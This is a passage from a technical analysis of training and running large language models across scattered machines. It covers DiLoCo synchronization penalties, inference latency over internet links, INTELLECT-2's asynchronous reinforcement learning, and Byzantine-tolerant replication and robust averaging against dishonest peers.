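The experiments also varied the interval between synchronizations from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results, probably because the outer momentum is meant for larger and less frequent updates. At intervals longer than one step, the loss rose with the interval, but more slowly for larger models.

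### From eight copies to 10,000

These experiments are the basis for Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for eight copies. To extrapolate, Epoch AI assumes that every doubling of the number of copies multiplies the cost by the same amount. Eight copies are three doublings, so each doubling costs a factor of 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.14. For M copies,

compute-equivalent loss = 1.5^(log M ÷ log 8)

For 10,000 copies, the exponent is 4.43 and the result is about 6. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate and says a network could make up for the loss by training longer or using more machines.

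The extrapolation covers more than 13 doublings but is based on data from three, and the result depends heavily on which model it starts from. The factor of 1.5 matches the 335-million-parameter model in the table. The same calculation gives 35 if it starts from the 35-million model and 2.7 if it starts from the 2.4-billion model. The 2.7 figure is a better guide to the large models that a network of 10,000 peers would presumably train.

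It also depends on the formula. Charles and colleagues fitted a joint law for models of any size and any number of copies:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Converted into computation, this gives a factor of 1.6 for eight copies and almost 9 for 10,000. Another of the researchers' formulas, L ≈ A × N^(α + βM) + C, predicted held-out results better. Because the number of copies, M, is in the exponent, extending this formula to 10,000 copies would multiply the part of the loss that depends on model size by roughly a billion. The formula works for one to eight copies but is useless far outside that range, and there is no evidence in the data that the simpler power law does any better there.

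One reason to suspect that 6 is too low is that each copy's batches would be very small. DeepSeek v3 used a batch of about 63 million tokens. Split among 10,000 copies, that is 6,300 tokens per copy at each step, or about three of the short texts in the experiments by Charles and colleagues, so each copy's gradients would be very noisy. The copies would probably also have to synchronize less often than every 30 steps, since the home connections in Epoch AI's calculations need hundreds of steps between exchanges.

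However, Epoch AI's rule depends on the number of copies of the model, which can be much smaller than the number of machines. If 10,000 machines formed groups of 16 and each group split one copy among its members, there would be 625 copies, and the rule would give 3.5 instead of 6. The machines in each group would then have to wait for each other's activations, as they did in Orion-100B.

### Better optimizers and better averaging

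Later experiments used more copies but smaller models. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 copies, keeping the total computation constant. DiLoCo became steadily worse as they added copies. Their alternative, IsoLoCo, combines the copies by breaking the averaged update for each weight matrix into independent directions and giving every direction the same strength, so that a few strong ones do not dominate. IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo, and its advantage grew with the number of copies. The advantage also held for different intervals between synchronizations and for models of up to a billion parameters.

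Changing the inner optimizer also helps. MuLoCo, which Benjamin Thérien and colleagues published in 2025, replaces AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each copy's own steps across directions. With 32 or more copies, combining Muon with IsoLoCo gave the lowest loss of all the methods Horoi and colleagues tried.

Belilovsky and colleagues explain that spreading the noise evenly across directions helps because, for a given total amount of noise, it minimizes the noise in the worst direction. They tested several optimizers with 8 to 96 copies, and compared each with standard training that used the same optimizer. SOAP and SPlus, two that spread the noise evenly, kept up best as the number of copies grew. The researchers also found a remedy that takes less computation. AdamW's running estimate of gradient size normally covers a fixed number of steps, which contain fewer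 tokens when each copy has a smaller batch. Making the estimate cover more steps to compensate let IsoLoCo with AdamW outperform MuLoCo, whose optimizer needs much more computation.

At 96 copies, the best optimizers reduced the deterioration by as much as 6 percent compared with existing methods. If this means 6 percentage points, the existing methods must have raised the loss by about 6 percent or more, and on the curve of Charles and colleagues, making up for a 6 percent higher loss takes 3.4 times the computation. Epoch AI's rule predicts only 2.4 times for 96 copies. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and data, but it suggests that the rule underestimates the extra computation needed for small models with older optimizers. For all the optimizers, the gap to standard training narrowed as the models and their training data grew.

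The conversion is also useful for judging the improvements. Horoi and colleagues developed a version of IsoLoCo that speeds up training by about 15 percent but raises the loss by about 0.45 percent, an increase they call negligible. By the same curve, making up that increase takes about 10 percent more computation, which cancels most of the gain.

### Google's runs with eight learners

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports no visible penalty with eight copies of the model. The method is mainly a defense against hardware failures. In standard training, all chips work in lockstep, so one broken chip stops the rest until the system reconfigures. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into learners, each of which trains its own copy and never waits for the others. A central program called the synchronizer runs on ordinary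 processors and, as in Streaming DiLoCo, synchronizes one group of parameters at a time while training continues. It can proceed with an update from a single learner, but it uses any spare time to wait for more, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.

One of the team's experiments shows how chips can be fully busy while their work is wasted. Eight learners, running at different speeds on two generations of chips, trained a 2-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

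| Rule for the synchronizer | Useful time | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after one report | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one report and a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the short wait, the synchronizer usually combined reports from only one learner at a time, and the model became much worse even though no chip was ever idle. Adding the wait restored quality without taking more time.

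The team compared training with eight learners to standard training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and on two mixture-of-experts models. Test scores were about equal in every case. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the text average was 69.8 with eight learners and 70.1 with standard training, and the image averages were 58.8 and 58.7, respectively.

These scores cannot rule out a penalty as large as the one Charles and colleagues found. In the team's own runs, a 2-billion-parameter model scored five or six points higher on the text tests after training on 128 billion tokens than after 26 billion. At that rate, a factor of 1.25, which means wasting a fifth of the computation, would lower the text average by about 0.8 points. Standard training runs that differed only in how many chips were available at each moment varied by half a point. The evidence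 against a large penalty, such as a factor of 2, is stronger than the evidence against a small one. The true penalty may also be lower than 1.25, because the team averages the size and direction of the learners' updates separately, which it found to work better as the number of learners grows.

### When loose coupling saves computation

At very large scale, failures can waste more computation than drift does. The Google team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, so that with 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. At that size, standard training spent only 40 percent of its time on useful work, even when it could drop broken chips and continue, compared with 80 percent for training with eight learners. The last column of the table below divides the gain in useful time by 1.25, the penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters. A value above 1 means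 that splitting the cluster saves computation overall.

| Chips | Useful time, one learner | Useful time, eight learners | Gain | Gain after a penalty of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 300,000 | 80% | 96% | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 1.52 | 1.21 |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 2.00 | 1.60 |

With this penalty, protection from failures alone would justify splitting a run among eight learners starting somewhere between 300,000 and 600,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centers in December 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the penalty is zero, splitting is worthwhile at every size in the table. At 2.4 million chips, sixteen learners would raise useful time to 86 percent, a further gain of 7 to 8 percent, but doubling the copies again would lose about as much compute at the 2.4-billion-parameter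 rate.

The team chose the failure rate as a severe test, and its physical runs used thousands of chips, not millions. The savings also go to an owner who would otherwise run one very large cluster synchronously. A volunteer network competing with a much smaller data center gains little, because the data center rarely fails.

Splitting a run also lets a developer use chips that are free for only part of the day. In another Google experiment, four learners trained throughout and others joined intermittently, with the total computation held constant. When the added learners doubled the capacity, training took 25 percent less time, and test scores did not fall. Standard training took 2 percent longer with the same extra chips than without them, because adding them took time.

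### Two sites and thousands of peers

The penalty depends on the number of model copies, not on the number of chips or the distance between them. Two data centers with 100,000 chips each can train with only two copies, because the chips within each data center synchronize at every step. Runs with two copies have consistently done well. Core Automation, an AI company, reported in November 2026 that a run split between two sites slightly outperformed standard training with equal computation. Charles and colleagues got similar results from two-copy runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters.

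The improvement in such results came from DiLoCo's extra momentum step, which a single data center could use too, rather than from splitting the model. Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication but still applies the outer momentum step every 30 steps. It beat standard training at every size. At 10 billion parameters, one copy and two copies both reached a loss of 2.086, against 2.090 for standard training. Measured against one DiLoCo copy instead of standard training, the penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters rises from 1.25 to about 1.36.

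Batch size affects the comparison in the opposite direction. A developer with many chips can finish sooner by using larger batches, but the results of standard training worsen quickly as batches grow. DiLoCo's results worsen less, and the best total batch size for eight copies is about twice that for one. As batches grow, DiLoCo does better than standard training first with two and four copies, and eventually with eight. The penalties in the table of measurements assume that the data center can use its ideal batch size, but a developer in a hurry may need a larger one.

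Small networks also have less opportunity to tune their runs. Charles and colleagues used two methods to predict the settings for a single DiLoCo copy at 10 billion parameters, and got losses of 2.103 and 2.086. The difference is equivalent to about 19 percent of the computation, three times the penalty for using four copies.

For a run like Covenant-72B, which combined about 17 updates per round, Epoch AI's rule gives a compute-equivalent loss of 1.7. Starting from the 2.4-billion-parameter result instead gives 1.4. The lower figure is more plausible because Covenant-72B is 30 times larger than the 2.4-billion-parameter model, and good tuning could reduce the loss further. The gap between SparseLoCo with eight peers and standard training is equivalent to about 8 percent more computation. Charles and colleagues' results imply 42 percent for a model of similar size, but the SparseLoCo peers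 synchronized twice as often.

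## Estimating the cost of running a model across scattered machines

Peers can save time in training by exchanging data less often, but they can't do this when generating text with a model split among them. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the first peer can't start on a new token until the last peer has finished the previous one, and every token has to cross every link.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin et al., 2023) compares the number of transfers needed for training and generation. In training, all the tokens of a text pass through the model together, so the number of transfers depends only on the number of stages (groups of layers on different peers). In generation, it also grows with the length of the text. With eight stages, training on a 1,000-token text takes 14 transfers, seven forward and seven back,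 while generating the same text takes about 8,000.

### The delay for each token

For a single user,

time per token = sum over all stages of (compute time + delay + message size ÷ bandwidth)

Suppose a model is split into eight stages and each hop takes 50 milliseconds, including the hop that returns the new token to the start. The network delay is 8 × 50 = 400 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 2.5 tokens per second. A 1,000-token answer takes almost seven minutes, even if the chips compute instantly. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) describes software designed for internet delays of 100 milliseconds. With that delay on every hop, the speed would fall to 1.25 tokens per second.

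Extra bandwidth barely helps a single user. In a model as wide as GPT-3, the activations for one token take up about 24 kilobytes, which a 100 Mbps connection can send in 2 milliseconds.

Borzunov and colleagues' experiments with Petals, their volunteer network for running large models, support this arithmetic. They ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three servers and raised the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds. Each token makes four hops, from the user through three servers and back, so the formula predicts an extra 200 milliseconds. The measured time per token rose from 437 to 637 milliseconds. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second made no difference. With 12 servers, the formula predicts an extra 650 milliseconds, but the measured increase was about 950, so the formula may underestimate the delay in long chains.

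### Serving more requests at once

While one user's token is traveling, the chips can work on other requests. Peers also process requests in batches, since a chip can read its share of the weights once and use it for the whole batch. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured 67 milliseconds per step for a single request and 80 milliseconds for a batch of 64.

To keep every stage busy, the network needs several batches in progress:

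number of batches = number of stages × (1 + hop delay ÷ compute time per stage)

If each of the eight stages computes for 10 milliseconds, the network needs 48 batches in progress at once to keep every stage busy. It then finishes a batch every 10 milliseconds, although each user still waits 480 milliseconds for a token.

Memory limits this approach. For each request in progress, the peers store a key-value cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the cache for a 4,096-token text takes 1.25 gigabytes. With 32 such requests in each of the 48 batches, each peer would need 240 gigabytes for its share of the caches. Smaller batches need less memory but use the chips less efficiently. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, eight batches of 32 took 4.5 times as long to process as one batch of 256.

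Their system, DeServe, moves the caches of waiting batches to the computer's ordinary memory and fetches them back just before the chip needs them. It generated 434 tokens per second between the eastern and western United States, with a delay of 58 milliseconds, compared with 445 in one place. The standard serving program vLLM, splitting the model in the same way, fell from 89 to 37. Wu and colleagues report a 6.7- to 12.6-fold improvement over vLLM, but DeServe was already five times as fast without any delay. DeServe's 2.5 percent loss is a better measure of how much the network slows a well-designed system.

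However, the method does not make any individual answer arrive sooner, so it suits work that can wait, such as processing a collection of documents. There is a market for such work. OpenAI offers half-price processing to customers who accept a wait of up to 24 hours.

### Fewer stages and drafted tokens

A single user gains more from a shorter chain. With four stages instead of eight, the example network would generate 5 tokens per second. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few stages as possible. Any remaining chips hold more copies, which serve more users without lengthening the chain.

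Moving caches to ordinary memory can also shorten the chain, because it leaves room for more layers on each chip. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, BloomBee, that used this method to run LLaMA-30B on two chips instead of three. Over links of 20 megabits per second, the two chips generated 22 percent more tokens than the three had.

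Speculative decoding produces several tokens per trip through the network. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If each pass yields four tokens, the eight-stage network produces 10 tokens per second instead of 2.5, ignoring computation time. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 2.59 times. The tests used data-center links of 100 gigabits per second, so the result doesn't show how much time the method would save on internet connections. They also relaxed the check for less important tokens, so the output can differ from what the large model would produce alone.

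Drafting also makes each message larger, because the peers have to pass on activations for every candidate token, including those that the large model will reject. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which drafting starts to pay. Without the terms for computation, their formula is

minimum bandwidth = B × (N − a) × D ÷ ((a − 1) × delay)

B is the number of requests in a batch, N the number of candidates per request, a the average number of tokens gained per pass, and D the size of one token's activations. For LLaMA-30B, D is about 13 kilobytes. With 16 candidates, three tokens gained per pass and a delay of 50 milliseconds, serving one user requires 14 megabits per second, and serving a batch of 32 requires about 440.

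Drafting and batching therefore compete for the same bandwidth. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 requests, drafting raised throughput by 12.5 percent in a data center and by 1 percent at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, it lowered throughput by 21 percent, even though BloomBee discarded 60 percent of the candidates before sending on the rest.

Even with these methods combined, network delay limits how fast each user gets tokens. With four stages, four tokens per pass and 50 milliseconds per hop, a user gets at most 20 tokens per second, however fast the chips are.

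### Measured speeds

The table compares Petals with later systems. The last column gives how fast the same chips ran in one place, if the researchers measured it.

| System | Model | Chips and links | Speed | In one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176B | 3 A100s; simulated 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms round trip | 1.23 tokens/s, one user | 2.46 |
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176B | 14 mixed GPUs in Europe and North America; 100–1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 tokens/s, one user | – |
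| Parallax, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 5 RTX 5090s and 2 RTX 4090s; 10 ms delay | 0.40 requests/s | – |
| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA-30B | 3 RTX 5090s; simulated 500 Mbit/s | 103 tokens/s, 32 requests | 117 |
| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA-30B | 3 RTX 5090s; simulated 20 Mbit/s | 67 tokens/s, 32 requests | 117 |
| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA-30B | 3 GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada; 280–643 Mbit/s | 108 tokens/s, 32 requests | – |

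Petals had an overhead factor of 2 for elapsed time in the simulated network, but it can save time for someone with a single GPU. That person could otherwise run BLOOM only by repeatedly loading its layers from ordinary memory, which Borzunov and colleagues calculate would give at most 0.18 tokens per second. Petals was more than four times as fast on the intercontinental network.

Petals can also recover when a server leaves and its cache is lost. The user's computer keeps a copy of everything it sent to each stage, and a replacement server rebuilds the cache from that copy. In a test with a smaller model and 1,024-token texts, a failure rate of one in a thousand transfers slowed Petals from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens per second, and slowed a system that restarted after every failure from 15.5 to 0.5.

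BloomBee's overhead factors are 1.14 at 500 megabits per second and 1.75 at 20. Its 108 tokens per second over real internet links is the total for 32 requests, so each user received only 3.4. (The paper's text describes the three GPUs as an A100 and two RTX 4090s, but one of its tables lists RTX 5090s.)

These factors probably understate the overhead relative to a commercial service. An RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 terabytes per second from memory, so reading all of LLaMA-30B's 16-bit weights takes about 36 milliseconds. At that speed, 32 requests could together generate nearly 900 tokens per second, but BloomBee reached only 117 in the data center. Faster software would spend less time computing, so waiting on the same links would take up a larger share of its time.

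### When each peer holds the whole model

Serving is much easier when the whole model fits on each peer. The network then only has to send each request to a suitable peer and return the answer, which adds perhaps 100 milliseconds per answer instead of 400 milliseconds per token. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program of the same name that runs a request on the user's own machine or sends it to a peer that has already loaded the model. The program splits a model only when no single machine can hold it.

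The remaining overhead comes mostly from inefficient use of the network's chips. Wu and colleagues found that spreading 64 requests evenly over eight peers takes 6.9 times as much chip time as processing them in one batch on a single peer, and giving each request its own peer takes 53 times as much. A network with many users can fill its batches, but not if it offers many rarely used models. Peers may also sit idle between requests. To produce the same output, a peer that is busy for a third of the time it reserves for the network needs three times as many reserved hours as one that is always busy, though its owner may have had no other use for those hours.

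Weaker hardware limits which models the network can serve this way. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 130 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each. It fits on two H100s but needs eight RTX 4090s, so most home users would have to choose a smaller or compressed model. The customer also has to trust that the peer ran the model it promised, or pay to have that checked.

### Reinforcement learning

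Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at solving problems. Generating these attempts is most of the work, and the machines that do it do not need to communicate with each other. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, starting from the existing model QwQ-32B. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part. Contributors' machines generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, while one trusted cluster did all the training.

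At each step, the cluster collected 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. A program marked each attempt right or wrong and adjusted its score for length, and training made the higher-scoring attempts at each problem more likely. The cluster then sent the new weights to the contributors.

Prime Intellect trained the model asynchronously so that the contributors and the cluster did not have to wait for each other. The cluster trained on attempts from a version of the model two steps old while the contributors generated more. Each step contained eight updates to the parameters, so these attempts came from weights about 16 updates behind. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones. That test used texts of at most 2,048 tokens, so it is weaker evidence for large models with long answers.

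Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. A training step took about 22 minutes. A contributor with 100 megabits per second would need 83 minutes to download the weights, almost four steps, and its attempts would be even more out of date by the time they were finished. Uploads are far smaller. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and 4 bytes per token, all 4,096 attempts come to about 160 megabytes for the whole network.

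Jaghouar and colleagues report that the training chips were almost never idle. In the main run, a training step took 21 minutes, but it took about 29 minutes after each broadcast to collect enough checked attempts for a batch. The chips could have stayed busy only if the contributors' work on successive batches overlapped.

The contributors used about four times as much computation as the training cluster (the paper gives 4.5 in one place and roughly 4 in another). One reason is that training relies on comparing attempts at the same problem, so the cluster discards any group whose attempts all score the same, and the contributors have to generate more. But training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating it, so a ratio of 4.5 would require more than 13 generated tokens for every token used in training. The reported ratio may partly reflect the chips' capacity rather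 than the arithmetic they performed, because generation leaves much of that capacity unused.

This division of labor suits scattered machines better than pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Only the cluster updates the model, so there are no diverging copies to average over the network. If a contributor leaves, only a few unfinished attempts are lost. Generation needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, plus the caches, while training needs about 16 bytes per parameter. Contributors can also generate in large batches, because no user is waiting for an answer.

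Prime Intellect did not repeat the INTELLECT-2 run in a data center, so the run does not show how much the scattered machines cost by comparison. INTELLECT-2 scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B, with 78.8 against 76.6 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics test and 67.8 against 66.1 on a programming test. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already received. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used the same asynchronous approach but ran everything in a centralized setting.

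## Budgeting for dishonest participants: replication and robust averaging

The estimates so far assume that peers do their assigned work. In a permissionless network, some may send random numbers to collect a reward, copy another peer's update, or try to damage the model. Engineers call a participant Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including by lying and colluding. A network can have several machines repeat each computation, which multiplies the compute cost. It can also combine the peers' updates in a way that limits the harm from false ones. This costs much less but gives weaker protection.

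### How many liars a network can tolerate

The honest members of a network have to agree on certain facts, such as which updates to include in a round, even if dishonest members tell different things to different peers. If f of n participants may be liars, agreement over the internet requires

n ≥ 3f + 1

Four participants can therefore tolerate one liar, and 100 can tolerate 33. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives a short argument for this limit. It assumes that messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, so nobody can tell a silent participant from a slow one.

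1. All f liars may stay silent, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from n − f participants.
2. The f participants who have not answered may instead be honest but slow, in which case all f liars could be among those who did answer.
3. As few as n − 2f of the answers are then honest. They outnumber the f false ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

Digital signatures do not remove this limit. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains why with three groups, A, B and C. B is dishonest, and messages between A and C are slow. B tells A that it votes 1 and tells C that it votes 0. It looks to A as if C has crashed, so A settles on 1 with B's support. C likewise settles on 0. B's signatures on the two votes would prove the lie, but A and C decide before they can compare them.

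Even fast, reliable messages are not enough without signatures. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander and two lieutenants. One lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the other reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying.

With both signatures and a guaranteed delivery time, the limit falls to n ≥ 2f + 1, according to a later overview by Decentralized Thoughts (2021). Honest participants could agree among themselves even with more liars than this, but they would have to be the majority to prove the result to an outsider, such as a customer.

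All these limits depend on a known upper bound on f. Counting accounts does not provide one in a permissionless network, because one person can open thousands. Blockchains therefore often weight votes by stake, which is money that participants deposit and can lose. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo, 2026), for example, assumes that liars control less than a third of the stake, however many accounts they have.

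### The price of agreement

Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, reaches agreement with 3f + 1 machines, the minimum needed to tolerate f faulty ones. A leader assigns a number to each request and sends it to the other machines. Every machine then reports to all the others which request it received under that number. Once a machine has enough matching reports, it tells all the others that it is ready to commit, and it executes the request after 2f + 1 machines have reported that they are ready. Because every machine messages every other, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. Replacing a failed leader takes even more traffic, because the new leader has to pass on evidence collected from the others.

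*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol for blockchains with hundreds of machines, in which all votes go through the leader. The leader combines 2f + 1 partial signatures into one short signature that anyone can check. This adds a round of voting, and so some delay, but traffic grows only in proportion to n, even when the leader fails. The table shows how many signatures the machines receive per decision, ignoring constant factors.

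| | PBFT | HotStuff | PBFT, n = 100 | HotStuff, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest leader | n² | n | 10,000 | 100 |
| One leader fails | n³ | n | 1 million | 100 |
| f leaders fail in a row | f × n³ | f × n | 33 million | 3,300 |

Even PBFT usually adds little traffic to AI training. If a signature takes 100 bytes, replacing a leader among 100 machines moves roughly 100 megabytes in total, while one peer's compressed update in Covenant-72B is about 2 gigabytes. The machines only need to agree on a short record, such as the fingerprints of the 20 updates that count in a round, not on the updates themselves.

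Agreement protocols add a lot of computation when every machine also repeats the work. Castro and Liskov found that a file service running on PBFT was only 3 percent slower than an ordinary one. But tolerating one dishonest participant takes four machines, each of which executes every request. The overhead factor is therefore 1.03 for time and at least 4 for computation. This may be acceptable for a file service, where each request takes little work, but a factor of 4 would raise the computation for a training run the size of Covenant-72B from 4.8 × 10²³ to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

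### Repeating the computation

Executing requests takes fewer machines than agreeing on their order, so *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin et al., 2003) assigns the two jobs to different groups. Ordering still takes 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f dishonest ones, but these machines can be cheap. Once the order is fixed, execution takes only 2f + 1 machines, because the f + 1 honest ones always form a majority. Tolerating one dishonest machine then means executing each request three times instead of four.

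The bill still grows with the number of liars. In a network of 100 peers with up to 20 liars, 41 peers would have to repeat every task to guarantee an honest majority. A network can avoid this by accepting a small risk and giving each task to a random committee of k peers. If a share p of a large network is dishonest, the chance that liars hold the majority is

P = sum over all i > k/2 of C(k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k − i)

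where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of k. For a committee of five with 20 percent dishonest peers, liars win if they hold three, four or five seats:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 5.8 percent

| Committee size and compute factor | 10% dishonest | 20% dishonest | 30% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
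| 11 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Barbaccia and colleagues note that the risk falls exponentially as the committee grows. With 20 percent dishonest peers, every two extra members reduce it by roughly 40 percent. But the risk applies to each task separately, so a network that gives 1,000 tasks to committees of five would accept about 58 false results if the dishonest peers always coordinated. Reducing the risk to less than one in a million takes 51 members, and so 51 times the compute.

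The network can reduce this overhead by asking members one at a time and stopping when three answers match. The result is the same as if all five had voted, so the risk stays at 5.8 percent. If liars always give the same false answer, the committee needs an average of 3.6 members, and if nobody lies it needs three. However, some tasks take longer because they have to wait for a fourth or fifth member to repeat the work.

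Small networks have slightly better odds because each dishonest peer can fill only one seat. If four of 20 peers are dishonest, a randomly chosen committee of five has a dishonest majority 3.2 percent of the time. In networks of any size, the calculation no longer holds if an attacker can influence who sits on the committee.

Voting also requires honest machines to produce matching answers. Castro and Liskov assume that the same input always leads to the same output, but different types of GPU can round numbers differently, and these small differences can grow over many training steps. A lazy member might also wait to copy someone else's answer. To prevent this, members can first publish commitments to their answers, each mixed with a private random number, and reveal the answers only after everyone has committed.

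Replication suits inference better than training. Inference requests do not depend on each other, so a network can use a committee only for the answers that matter most. In training, each round builds on the last, so a false update that gets through affects every later version of the model. Other methods reduce the overhead by repeating only part of the work, or by letting one honest checker win a dispute against any number of liars.

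### Limiting the damage with robust averaging

In data-parallel training, the network averages the peers' updates, so the updates do not need to match. A single dishonest peer can move a plain average anywhere by sending a large enough update. Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
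- Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, measures how far each update is from the others. For every update, it adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, and it keeps only the update with the smallest total.
- Clipping shortens any update that is too far from a reference point. In a version that Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi proposed in 2021, the reference point v is an estimate such as the previous round's result, and τ is the largest distance allowed:

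v ← v + average of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ ÷ |xᵢ − v|)

- DRACO, which Lingjiao Chen and colleagues published in 2018, brings back some replication. It assigns each piece of training data to 2f + 1 peers and uses an error-correcting code, in the simplest case a majority vote, to recover the exact result that honest peers would have produced.

Suppose four honest peers want to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a liar sends −100. The honest peers' average is 1.075. The table shows what each rule produces, with v = 1 and τ = 0.5 for clipping.

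| Rule | Result | Liars tolerated among n peers | Extra training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −19.14 | None | None |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | Almost none |
| Krum | 1.0 | f, if n ≥ 2f + 3 | Almost none |
| Clipping | 0.96 | No fixed number; each can move the result by at most τ/n per round | Almost none |
| DRACO | 1.075 | f, with 2f + 1 copies of the work | 2f + 1 times as much |

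The rules take little computation. Even Krum, which compares every pair of updates, would need only about 4 × 10¹³ operations per round for 20 peers and a 72-billion-parameter model, less than a millionth of the training work. But the rules can slow learning, because they throw away information from honest peers. Krum uses only one update, so the model loses the main benefit of training with many peers, which is that their random errors cancel out. A common variant averages several of the best-scoring updates to recover part of this benefit.

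The median works poorly with the compressed updates that make training over the internet practical. Each peer in Covenant-72B leaves out more than 98 percent of the entries in its update, and these count as zero. An entry's median is therefore zero unless more than half of the peers choose that entry, so the model would hardly change.

A dishonest peer can also add a slight push in a harmful direction to each update without looking unusual, because honest updates to a model with billions of parameters differ from each other in many small ways. The push is too small to matter in one round but adds up over thousands. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed that rules that combine each round's updates in isolation can fail for this reason. They proposed that each peer send a running average of its updates, in which random noise cancels out over time and a constant push becomes easier to notice.

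Robust averaging works worst when honest peers have different kinds of data. Suppose that eight of ten peers report a change of 0 and two report 10. The two may be liars, in which case the right answer is 0. They may also be the only honest peers with, say, medical texts, in which case the right answer is the average of all ten, which is 2. The reports are identical in both cases, so no rule can be right in both, and even the best compromise, 1, is always off by 1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this limit. If δ is the share of liars and ζ² measures how much honest gradients differ because of their data, no method can guarantee a squared error below a constant times

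δ × ζ²

More training does not reduce this error. A network that assigns every peer a random sample of the same text keeps ζ small, so it can use robust averaging with little error. A network in which hospitals or companies train on their own private data cannot assign samples this way, so it has to accept a larger error or find another way to identify honest participants.

DRACO avoids the problem because peers with the same data should send the same update, but it needs as much compute as ordinary replication. With four dishonest peers among 20, each piece of data would go to nine peers, which would take nine times the compute.

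### How Gauntlet scores updates

Gauntlet, the scoring system in Covenant-72B, tests whether each update improves the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A machine called a validator evaluates the updates in several steps.

1. It runs quick checks on many peers. Updates must arrive on time and in the right format, and a few parameters from each peer's copy of the model must match the validator's. In the earlier run, a peer failed if its copy was more than about three steps out of date.
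2. It picks a few peers at random and measures how much each one's update, Δ, would reduce the loss L on a random sample of text. The factor β makes the trial step smaller than a real one, because a single update is noisy.

   score = L(θ) − L(θ − β × Δ)

3. It ranks these peers by score and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as a video game rates players after a match. Raw scores vary too much from round to round to compare directly, but the ranking within a round is more stable.
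4. It checks whether an update helps more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text. A peer that did its own work should usually pass. One that copied someone else's update should do no better on its assigned text than on any other, so its running average, μ, stays near zero.
5. It multiplies the rating by μ and selects the peers with the highest results. Every failed quick check reduces μ by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of it.

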